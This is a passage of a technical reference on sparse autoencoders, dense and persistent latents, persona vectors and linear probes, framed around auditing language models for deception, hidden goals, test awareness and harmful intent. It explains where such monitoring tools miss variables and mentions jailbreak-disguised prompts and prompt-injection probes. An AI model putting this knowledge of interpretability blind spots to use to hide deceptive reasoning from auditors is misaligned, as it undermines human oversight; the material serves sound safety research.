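The last class is defined only by geometry. In most layers, one pair of latents pointing in opposite directions reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Nobody has a clear interpretation of these latents, and changing the SAE's width or sparsity did not remove them or add many more.

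The team estimates that these classes together explain less than half of the dense latents. Even that is generous, because the principal-component latents and some of the nullspace latents have a category but no known meaning. The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary, and a few latents meet more than one of them.

SAEs can therefore find dense variables, whereas they can miss a concept as rare as a particular chemical element. Interpreting the dense latents is harder than finding them. Most of those that researchers have identified concern grammar, position or the mechanics of output, and none has an established link to deception or to a model's awareness of being tested. This is only weak evidence that dense variables for deception or test awareness don't exist, because Gemma 2 2B is a small model, the test texts were mostly ordinary documents, and the classes of latents reflect properties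 that were easy to test automatically.

### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

The context-binding latents are the most relevant to audits because they follow the content of a text. They appear mainly in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of consecutive tokens. Each one often seems to have a specific meaning within a text, but that meaning seems to change from one text to another.

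In a text about a casino, one latent of a pair in layer 12 fired on facts about the casino, and the other fired on passages about the search for a buyer. In another text, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may work like a register that stores which of the current text's main ideas is active.

To test this, they gave Gemma 2 2B texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired. The model then continued each text, first normally and then while being steered towards one latent or the other. To steer it, they removed the activation's component along the pair's line and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

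The team counted how often steering changed the verdict, and how many of those changes went in the intended direction. If steering had no systematic effect, about half of them would. For two of the pairs, the shares were 76.5 and 81.5 percent.

They then repeated the judging with phrases on which the latents had fired in other texts. Across the eleven best-performing pairs, the judge called 53 to 80 percent of continuations unclear, compared with 2 to 5 percent when the phrases came from the same text.

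Part of that gap arises because a continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other passages from that text more than passages from unrelated texts, whichever latent the team uses for steering. The correct changes of verdict are better evidence, because there both sets of phrases come from the same text. Sun and colleagues also cannot rule out that each latent has one constant meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise.

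Either way, a fixed label would be of little use to an auditor. When the team asked a language model to explain one of these latents, it gave specific answers, such as childhood trauma or a particular series of novels, if the examples came from a single text, but descriptions such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" if they came from different texts. An auditor searching the labels for signs of deception would skip that last label, even if the latent separated what the audited model was telling the user from what it was concealing in some conversation. The auditor would have to interpret the latent separately in each conversation to catch this.

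### Dense latents in other models and designs

Anthropic found interpretable dense latents in a much larger dictionary for one of its Claude models. The dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the outputs of some of the model's components from their inputs instead of reconstructing a single activation. Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten most frequently active of its 30 million latents and found plausible interpretations for six. Most of the six concerned grammar or how text divides into tokens. One responded to content words, one to commas, and one to places where a sentence or clause could end.

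Chen and Batson were surprised to find such latents, because they expected such a wide dictionary to split them into rarer ones. Since the latents had not been split, the researchers suspected that all ten have an interpretable role. But their interpretations were best attempts from reading examples, which they did not check with a test like the steering experiment, and ten latents are a very small sample.

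The ten latents did not form opposite pairs. Even the two whose meanings were closest to opposite, for likely and unlikely sentence endings, had a similarity of only $-0.14$. This does not contradict the results from Gemma, because a pair in an SAE represents two ends of one line in an activation. A transcoder's latents represent steps in a computation, and there is no reason for those steps to have opposite effects.

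The results for Gemma's principal-component latents may not carry over to other models either. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few dimensions take extremely large values on some tokens. As a result, the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers. An SAE can reconstruct this component with one latent that points along it, or with several latents that each point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. A TopK SAE's training objective doesn't favor any one solution, so each training run finds a different set of latents.

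These latents often look like the most important ones in the dictionary, because removing one disturbs the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, but in Gemma 2 2B, 87 percent of the top 50 recurred. Two of Gemma's latents aligned closely with the first principal component and appeared in every run, which fits the opposite pair that Sun and colleagues describe.

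The dominant component can also inflate a dictionary's explained variance. For Qwen2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only two thirds of the variance outside the first principal component.

Delisle and Tan found that a penalty on the size of latent values largely fixes the disagreement between runs. In GPT-2, the share of top latents that recurred across runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Another remedy is to remove the component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. No latent then represents the information in the component, so an auditor would have to examine it separately.

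The dominant component is not always a dense variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the large values occur almost entirely on the first token, and leaving out that token reduces the component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share stays at 99.7 percent without the first token.

### Why the usual penalty permits dense latents

Google DeepMind's interpretability team offers an explanation for why SAEs have dense latents at all. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results from a project on detecting harmful requests, including a study of dense latents. They point out that the usual penalty for JumpReLU SAEs, which counts the active latents on each token, controls only the average firing frequency. If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens and the dictionary has $M$ latents, the average penalty is

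$$\lambda \sum_i p_i = \lambda M \bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the mean frequency. Two latents that each fire on 20 percent of tokens cost exactly as much as one that fires on 39 percent and one that fires on 1 percent. If a dense latent helps reconstruction enough, the SAE can keep it and make other latents rarer to compensate.

The same applies to TopK SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fixes how many latents are active on each token but not how often each latent is active. If K equals the number of dimensions $d$ in the activation, $d$ pairs of latents with opposite directions can reconstruct every activation perfectly, with one latent from each pair active on each token. Each latent would then fire on about half of the tokens. Any set of $d$ perpendicular directions would work equally well, so we would learn nothing about the model's variables from the latents. A smaller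 K rules out reconstructing every activation this way, but a dictionary can still include some of these pairs.

DeepMind's remedy is to add a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Leaving out constants, the new penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens costs only 1 percent more than before. One that fires on 40 percent costs five times as much.

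The linear term is important for rare variables. Smith and colleagues note that a penalty with only the squared term would push all frequencies towards the average, leaving few latents that fire very often or very rarely. Keeping the linear term avoids this and leaves the lower end of the distribution mostly unchanged.

The team tested the penalty in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed most of the dense latents and left the other frequencies roughly unchanged. At the same average number of active latents, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the usual penalty but still compared well with TopK.

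Removing dense latents also affects how interpretable a dictionary appears, but the size of the effect depends on how scores are averaged. Like Korznikov and colleagues, the team scored each latent by how well a language model could predict its activity from a description. Researchers usually weight all latents equally in the average, so a few dense ones have very little effect on it.

Suppose a dictionary has 99,900 latents that score 0.8 for interpretability and each fire on one token in 100,000, and 100 latents that score 0.1 and each fire on 40 percent of tokens. The unweighted average score is 0.80, but about 40 of the 41 latents active on a typical token are low-scoring. Weighting each score by how often the latent fires gives an average of 0.12, which better describes what an auditor would see on a given token.

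DeepMind found no clear pattern in the ordinary averages of interpretability. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, most SAEs became less interpretable as more latents were active per token. SAEs trained with the new penalty usually had better weighted scores than the standard JumpReLU SAE. Their interpretability also rose again once enough latents were active, which the team could not explain.

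### What removing dense latents could hide

Smith and colleagues doubt whether removing dense latents is the right goal. The latents may represent real variables that nobody has interpreted. The penalty might also just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret, which they call "sweeping the problem under the rug".

The penalty is clearly lower when several latents split the tokens on which one latent would fire. With $p_0 = 0.1$, it is $2.0\lambda$ for one latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens and $0.72\lambda$ in total for five latents that divide those tokens equally. The usual penalty is $0.4\lambda$ in both cases. Each of the five would probably fire in a particular kind of text, and its label would probably describe that text instead of the variable they share. A suspicion of being tested could end up as one latent for exam questions, one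 for programming tasks and one for ethical dilemmas. Together, the latents would still contain the information, but no single latent would show that the model had the same suspicion in all three kinds of text.

Standard SAEs already do some of this. According to *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post accompanying a set of public dictionaries, absorption breaks up standard SAEs' latents for common concepts such as parts of speech. The Matryoshka design should preserve these concepts better.

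*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a major public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. It reports that a strong frequency penalty can eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that all the released dictionaries used a frequency penalty. They also used a Matryoshka loss, which helps to keep common concepts whole, while the penalty discourages latents from firing as often as those concepts occur.

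McDougall and colleagues suggest using these dictionaries to check whether models are planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals. The absence of dense latents in the dictionaries is not good evidence that Gemma 3 has no dense variables. Sun and colleagues' results from Gemma 2 suggest that it does have them, and they argue that SAEs should reserve capacity for dense subspaces instead of penalising them. Nobody has yet traced what happens to a known dense variable, such as position in a text, when the penalty removes its latents. The variable could move into rarer latents, the reconstruction error or the bias.

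Filtering out dense latents after training is less drastic, because the auditor can still go back to them, but it can exclude latents worth keeping. In every context-binding pair that Sun and colleagues tested, at least one latent fired on more than 20 percent of tokens. A 10 percent cutoff would exclude that latent along with those for commas and sentence position, even though it may carry information about what the model is currently treating as the main subject.

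## Variables that stay the same through a whole conversation

The dense variables that worry auditors most change more slowly than position in a sentence or the first letter of the next token. A model might keep the same persona, goal or suspicion of being tested throughout a conversation. Whether an SAE has a latent for such a variable depends partly on whether the variable ever changes in the SAE's training data.

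### How the decoder bias absorbs a constant

The derivation here is this reference's own. As in the earlier loss calculation, a variable has size $a$ on a share $p$ of the training tokens and is 0 on the rest. Even without a latent for it, the SAE can reconstruct part of it with the decoder bias. If the bias has size $b$ along the variable's direction, the expected squared error is

$$p(a-b)^2 + (1-p)b^2$$

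The error is smallest when $b = pa$, the variable's average. It then equals the variable's variance, $p(1-p)a^2$. A latent can only help by reducing this remaining error.

| Share of tokens, $p$ | Best size of the bias | Error left without a latent | The same for $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.01a$ | $0.0099a^2$ | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | $0.5a$ | $0.25a^2$ | 1 |
| 0.99 | $0.99a$ | $0.0099a^2$ | 0.04 |
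| 1 | $a$ | 0 | 0 |

When the variable is always on, the bias reconstructs it perfectly. The bias adds nothing to the sparsity penalty, which applies only to latents, and in a TopK SAE it does not take up one of the K places. Adding a latent for the variable therefore does not lower the training loss, however wide the dictionary is.

When the bias alone represents a variable, the error is as small for a variable that is on 99 percent of the time as for one that is on 1 percent of the time, but a latent for the first incurs a much larger sparsity penalty. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, replacing the bias with a latent that fires whenever the variable is present raises the expected loss from 0.04 to 1.73 at $p = 0.99$. The useful latent in this case fires on the 1 percent of tokens where the variable is absent, which is the kind of reversed latent that Dorrell's theory predicts.

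In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on toy data generated from two independent variables of size 1, active on 25 and 20 percent of samples. The latent learned the more common variable, and the bias learned the direction of the other at a size of 0.2, which is exactly $pa$. That variable was far from constant and lacked a latent only because the SAE had just one, but the result confirms that the bias learns the average of whatever the latents don't capture.

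Chanin and colleagues also found that an SAE with too few latents mixes variables that have no latent of their own into the latents for correlated variables. They saw signs of this in Gemma 2 2B at every width they tested, up to 65,536 latents, though wider SAEs showed less mixing. A persistent variable without its own latent could therefore be weakly represented in many other latents. For example, if a variable for suspected testing is active mainly when the input contains exam questions, the latents for exam questions might partly encode it.

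Some researchers remove the constant part of the activations before training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the average training activation from every input and notes that the latents then capture variation around that average rather than an offset shared by all examples.

The variable becomes visible again if the training data includes text without it. Adding an equal amount of such text lowers $p$ to 0.5, where the remaining error is largest. If such text makes up only 1 percent of the data, the remaining error is just $0.0099a^2$. The new text should otherwise resemble the old, because a single latent could represent the variable together with any other differences.

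Showing the SAE text without the variable only after training does not produce a latent for it. The bias then adds the variable to the reconstruction even though the activation does not contain it. This mismatch adds to the reconstruction error or distorts the values of latents whose directions overlap with the variable's. When an auditor applies a dictionary trained on web text to chats in which the model plays an assistant throughout, the activations can instead contain a variable that the bias does not add.

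Many personas and goals stay the same within a conversation but differ between conversations, so the bias cannot absorb them completely. A standard SAE still handles them inefficiently, because it treats each token separately and applies the sparsity penalty to the same latent every time.

### Averaging over a turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce this cost by averaging first and decomposing afterwards. For a turn $T$, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, they compute

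$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct $\bar{x}$. A variable that has size $a$ on every token keeps that size in the average, while one that is active on a tenth of the tokens shrinks to $a/10$. Random fluctuations that are independent between tokens shrink with the square root of the turn's length, so over 100 tokens they also fall to a tenth. The auditor then has one set of active latents to read for the whole turn instead of one for each token.

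The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, at layer 19, about 70 percent of the way through the model. They trained the dictionary on about 1.58 million assistant turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It had 32,768 latents, with an average of 128 active per turn. For comparison, they trained a per-token SAE of the same size on 266 million tokens from the same data.

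In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The turn-averaged SAE's most active latents included one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and one for confidently stating incorrect facts. The per-token SAE's most active latents were about digits and numerical reasoning, and none were about the mistake.

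Der and colleagues chose this example by hand because the contrast was clear. The first label may also overstate what its latent detects. That latent's strongest examples are wrong answers to nearly identical puzzles, so if chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a latent that detects only the puzzle would fire on the same texts. The second latent's examples are more varied and include a claim that 119 is the largest prime number below 100.

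A larger test used 2,000 new turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given only the labels of the active latents, Claude picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95 percent with the per-token SAE. But when Claude compared the labels with a summary of the turn's topic, tone, persona and other general properties, it judged the turn-averaged labels more complete 77 percent of the time. That figure is from Anthropic's June 2026 summary of the work; the full paper reports 80 percent.

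That preference is somewhat fragile. It fell to 51 percent, close to chance, when the team supplied the beginning of Claude's answer, a common way to control its format. Another measure, which compared the labels with the summaries by text similarity and used no judge, also favoured the turn-averaged SAE, but only by 0.66 to 0.62 or 0.65, depending on how the team combined the per-token latents.

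The lower score for telling turns apart reflects the information lost by averaging over each turn. The held-out turns had about 168 tokens on average, so a variable that is active on one token keeps only 1/168 of its size. Leaving it out adds about 1/28,000 as much squared error as leaving out an equally strong variable that lasts the whole turn. If a model represented an intention to deceive only when choosing a false word, the average would barely change. Der and colleagues also note that models sometimes gather information about a sentence at its full stop, which averaging weights the same as any other token.

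A nested version of the SAE uses half of its latents to reconstruct the turn's average and all of them to reconstruct each token. It detected the wrong answer in the number puzzle and reconstructed tokens almost as well as the per-token SAE, but it was rated more complete in only about a third of the comparisons.

Averaging does not remove the problem with the bias, because the turn-averaged SAE also has a decoder bias, and anything that all assistant turns share is constant when the training data contains only assistant turns. In a separate test at four layers, SAEs trained only on assistant turns reconstructed user turns 1.5 to 3 times worse than assistant turns. Adding user turns to the training data cut the error on user turns by more than half. These results fit the argument about constants, although user turns also differ from assistant turns in wording and content.

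### Training latents to change slowly

Other designs keep the individual tokens but encourage some latents to persist from one to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20 percent of the latents for high-level content. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the values of these latents at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. Half of the extra loss, for a batch of $N$ texts, is

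$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

This is low when a token's latents resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those in other texts. The other half makes the same comparison starting from the previous token.

The loss favours variables that stay constant within a text but differ between texts, such as topic, and not variables that are constant everywhere. If the high-level latents had the same values in every text, all the similarities would be equal and each half of the loss would be $\log N$, no better than guessing. Bhalla and colleagues included the comparison with other texts because without it the latents could be perfectly steady within each text by never changing at all.

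On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE explained about as much variance as standard designs, and probes that used a few of its latents were better at identifying the subject of an exam question. The team also used it to compare preferred and rejected answers in a dataset of human judgements about chatbot safety, and found a pattern nobody had specified. Rejected answers activated latents for legal language, quotations and transition phrases, and this turned out to reflect the length of the answers. Raters often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a longer one that complied with a harmful request.

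Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide which latents should be slow. Each latent $j$ has a stored value $h_j$ that combines its past with its current activity $f_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \rho_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\rho_j)\, f_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the stored values. Training adjusts $\rho_j$ for each latent, up to a maximum of 0.999. At that maximum, half of a stored value remains after about 690 tokens. Most latents ended up fast, meaning their stored values decay quickly, and a few ended up slow. A probe on the slowest latents identified the current subject of a text nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using subject labels.

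The team also trained a temporal SAE for comparison and did not fully reproduce the earlier results. On Pythia-160M, its high-level latents fluctuated more than the others, scoring 0.18 against 0.11 on a measure where lower is steadier. Bhalla and colleagues had reported the reverse, with 0.09 for the high-level latents and 0.17 for the others. On Gemma 2 2B, the two studies' results agree.

For a test closer to auditing, Luo and colleagues used prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They replayed agents' transcripts through Gemma 2 2B and trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text to detect an injection. They applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. With standard SAE latents, its accuracy fell towards chance, but with the slowest 1 percent of the new latents, it stayed more accurate.

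Part of that result follows from the design. The SAE carries earlier values forward, so the signal could persist in the SAE after the language model no longer represents it. The team's steering experiment is better evidence that the directions affect the model's output. Pushing Gemma's activations along directions built from slow latents changed its answer about whether an injection had occurred more than using the other latents did. However, slow latents were harder to interpret. On Gemma, descriptions predicted their activity with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast latents.

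In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness of standard SAEs to their training objective, which sums a separate loss for each token and so in effect assumes that the latents at different tokens are independent. But in the models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of an activation's variance.

Temporal feature analysis divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer estimates the predictable part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code like that of a standard sparse autoencoder represents the rest. On web text, the predictable part accounted for about 80 percent of the size of the reconstruction but explained only 17 percent of the variance on its own, while the novel part explained 66 percent. A component that hardly changes would produce this pattern, because it can be large and still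 have little variance.

The team also separated Gemma 2 2B's activations into slow and fast components and compared each with the codes. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code scored 0.75 against the slow component, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. In chats, the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's more cleanly than SAE latents did.

This code is not sparse, so an auditor gets a smooth summary of the context instead of a short list of latents to label. Analyzing the code can still remove a constant variable. When Lubana and colleagues looked for events in stories, they first subtracted the average code to remove whatever all the tokens had in common.

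### Directions found by contrast

If a variable is hard to see because it never changes, researchers can try to make it change. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do this with prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Der and colleagues followed it for three traits:

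1. Write five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under each prompt.
3. Use another model to score the answers, and discard those that do not show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each side.

The persona vector is the first average minus the second. Anything the two averages share cancels out, which leaves the trait plus any other differences the prompts caused. The prompts create a dataset in which $p$ from the earlier calculation is about 0.5. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found vectors for seven traits (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour) in two open models.

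The method fails when prompts do not change the trait enough. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the method can miss weak early forms of a trait because too few answers pass the filter. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that models express some traits by default and that the standard procedure cannot extract a direction for some others. A vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked instead. A goal that a model pursued equally under both prompts would cancel in the subtraction, much as an SAE's bias would absorb it.

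Contrasting prompts can also help researchers search an existing dictionary. Der and colleagues ranked latents by how much more active they were under the encouraging prompts. For the evil persona, both the turn-averaged and the per-token SAE had highly ranked latents for harmful roleplay, so a standard SAE can have latents for a persona. But the rankings were noisy. For hallucination, the top turn-averaged latent was about declining to predict uncertain events, which is nearly the opposite of hallucinating. The team also excluded latents that were active on more than 20 percent of held-out data, which would remove a latent for any persona the model adopts most of the time.

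In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for persona directions without choosing one trait at a time. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles while answering 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles and applied principal component analysis. In every model, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical or bohemian roles, such as ghost or bard, to assistant-like ones, such as reviewer. The models' default behaviour lay close to the assistant end.

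The Assistant Axis itself is computed more simply, as the average activation during default behaviour minus the average over the roles. Lu and colleagues used it to track models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. The user's latest message alone predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis.

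A model's persona can therefore change considerably within a conversation, which gives any decomposition more variation to detect than a true constant would. The position also correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value) with how often the models complied with a harmful request on the next turn, and harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end.

### Which methods need a name for the variable

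| Method | What researchers specify in advance | Persistent variables it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged SAE | The span to average over | Those constant across the training turns |
| Temporal SAE | The share of latents for slow content | Those constant across texts |
| Persistent SAE | A maximum persistence | Those constant across the training data |
| Temporal feature analysis | How to predict from context | Those with no clear direction in the dense code |
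| Persona vector | The trait | Those that prompts do not change |
| Assistant Axis | A list of roles and a default | Those that are the same in every role |

Only persona vectors require a name for the particular variable. The Assistant Axis is an intermediate case, because Lu and colleagues chose the roles, with help from Claude, but did not build similarity to an assistant into the principal component analysis. They suspect that their list of roles misses some dimensions of persona.

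Calling a method unsupervised can hide the researchers' choice of categories. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) scores texts for deception and sycophancy with principal components of persona vectors and describes the scores as unsupervised. The scoring needs no labelled texts, but the personas come from sets that the researchers had defined as deceptive or honest, and as sycophantic or not.

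Comparing a model only with itself would not reveal a stance that it holds in every text, under every prompt and in every role. An auditor could instead compare the model with another version, such as the base model from before chat training. This requires directions to have similar meanings in both versions, and there is some evidence that they do. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found principal components nearly identical to the chat version's. But the difference between two versions would also include everything else that training changed.

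## Harmful intent in Gemma 2: sparse latents against a linear probe

A dictionary may have no latent for a variable because the model does not represent that variable. The counts of boroughs and elements in Claude could not rule this out. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test that could, from the same project as its penalty on dense latents. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe to confirm that the model represents whether a user's request has a harmful purpose, a variable that matters for safety. They then measured how well SAE latents detected harmful purpose.

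The team expected the probe to be more accurate on prompts like those it was trained on. They expected a classifier using only a few latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with few inputs is less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

### The prompts and the classifiers

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, even if the model failed to refuse.

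The dataset had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and an out-of-distribution set of 3,850 from other collections. The team disguised some prompts, either by adding text meant to get past a model's safety training to a harmful request or by putting harmful-looking text inside a harmless task. The out-of-distribution set used different disguises from the training set, so a classifier that reacted only to dangerous words or to a familiar disguise would do badly on it.

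The team built a classifier from $k$ latents by ranking all latents by how much their average value differed between harmful and harmless training prompts, keeping the top $k$, and fitting weights to those. A second way of choosing the latents gave similar results. Both methods need labels, so the test shows whether the dictionary contains the variable, but an auditor without labels would still have to find the right latents among thousands.

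### What the dictionary lost

Smith and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. A classifier using about 20 latents fit the training set and classified new prompts from the same collections almost perfectly, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the out-of-distribution set.

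The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes can draw on every active latent, so choosing too few latents cannot explain a poor result. The table shows how much lower their AUROC was than that of a probe on the original activations. The second row is for an SAE that the team trained further on chats.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts, same collections | Out of distribution |
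|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss of 0.048 means that the probe on the reconstruction ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe. A test on familiar prompts would have shown almost none of this loss.

This result could mean that the SAE discards information needed to recognise unfamiliar harmful prompts. It could also mean that the information survives in the reconstruction, but the probe learned a different direction that worked equally well on the training prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

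The SAE helped the team find a flaw in the training data. In an early version of the test, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences from the data. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false cues, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful the latents were.

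### Four explanations and what they mean for an audit

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the gap and suspect a mixture of them. The least favourable to SAEs is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The linear probe would then be adding up small contributions from very many concepts, and an auditor could not find a latent, or small group of latents, for harmful intent even in a perfect dictionary. They also consider that harmful intent may just be a vague category that depends on the values of whoever labelled the prompts, but they would then find it surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

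Research on refusal suggests that concepts may be hard to count. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions in a model's activations. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions had much the same effect of making the model refuse more often, even when the request was harmless. An auditor could count these kinds of refusal as several variables based on their directions, or as one based on their effect.

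Alternatively, the model may have a few relevant concepts that the SAE learned badly. An auditor might then find a latent for harmful requests, but could not conclude much when it failed to activate. The disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found between training runs makes this plausible. The dictionary may also lack some of the necessary directions altogether, so a classifier has to approximate them with whatever latents are available. The loss in the reconstruction fits this explanation best. Better training might solve either problem.

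The fourth explanation concerns the classifier more than the dictionary. If latents represent misleading cues as faithfully as real signs of harmful intent, nothing makes a classifier favor the real signs. This problem would matter less in an audit, because an auditor who reads the labels could discard the misleading latents by hand. The explanation is also unlikely to be complete, because the team had already removed the misleading cues it found.

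Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment does not test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have been content if the latents had done nearly as well as the probe. He took the size of the gap to mean that the dictionary lacked the right concepts, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE was poor. Marks's objection explains why the latents failed to beat the probe, but not why the reconstruction lost information.

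Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the test data. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then score below a probe fitted to the labels, although it might better predict the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse.

Nanda said that he would not have changed his mind about SAEs on this evidence alone. But SAEs had also done poorly in several other practical tests, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. The team still thought SAEs were promising for discovery, and latents helped some teams that audited models with planted flaws.

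### Comparisons on other tasks

The DeepMind test covers only one variable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the 113-task comparison that Peng and colleagues cite, mostly on the same model and layer. They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already has five ordinary classification methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then chose again with SAE classifiers included. An SAE classifier did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance on the test data, which suggests that some of those wins were luck.

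SAEs did not gain an advantage when training examples were few, when many labels were wrong, or when one class made up only 5 percent of the data. The last case is closest to an auditor's problem with rare behaviour, but the class was rare only in the classifier's training data. The SAEs themselves did not change, so the result is not evidence about concepts that are rare in the text an SAE learns from.

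On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, the latents often generalised worse than the probes, as in DeepMind's tests. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations and did not fire at all on the French phrase. An auditor who had read only English examples would have had no reason to suspect this. To test whether misleading latents caused such failures, the team had a language model rank each classifier's latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the unfamiliar data had lowered it, so misleading latents were not the main problem, at least on these tasks.

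Automatic labels were another source of error. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

One result favoured the latents. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the dataset's label in a quarter of cases. On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, the single latent was more accurate than either a probe or a larger group of latents because, unlike them, it had not been trained to reproduce the faulty labels. However, an ordinary probe could also help researchers find the mislabelled sentences.

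Another apparent success for SAEs shrank against stronger baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained SAE classifiers on each latent's highest value across the text, the SAEs' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent when they also used ordinary probes that combine information from several tokens.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* used SAEs for Gemma 2 to test whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. Linear probes also did better than latents here on questions from the same domain, and the latents transferred inconsistently to other domains. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than classifiers built from SAE latents. Deceptive behaviour is closer to what auditors most want to detect, but this result covers only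 deception for which researchers had labelled examples.

Peng and colleagues do not count such results against SAEs as a tool for discovery, because all these tasks begin with a known concept. But people can only discover a concept through a dictionary that contains it in a recognisable form. Harmful intent stands in here for a variable that nobody has thought of, and no single latent in the original dictionary represented it well.

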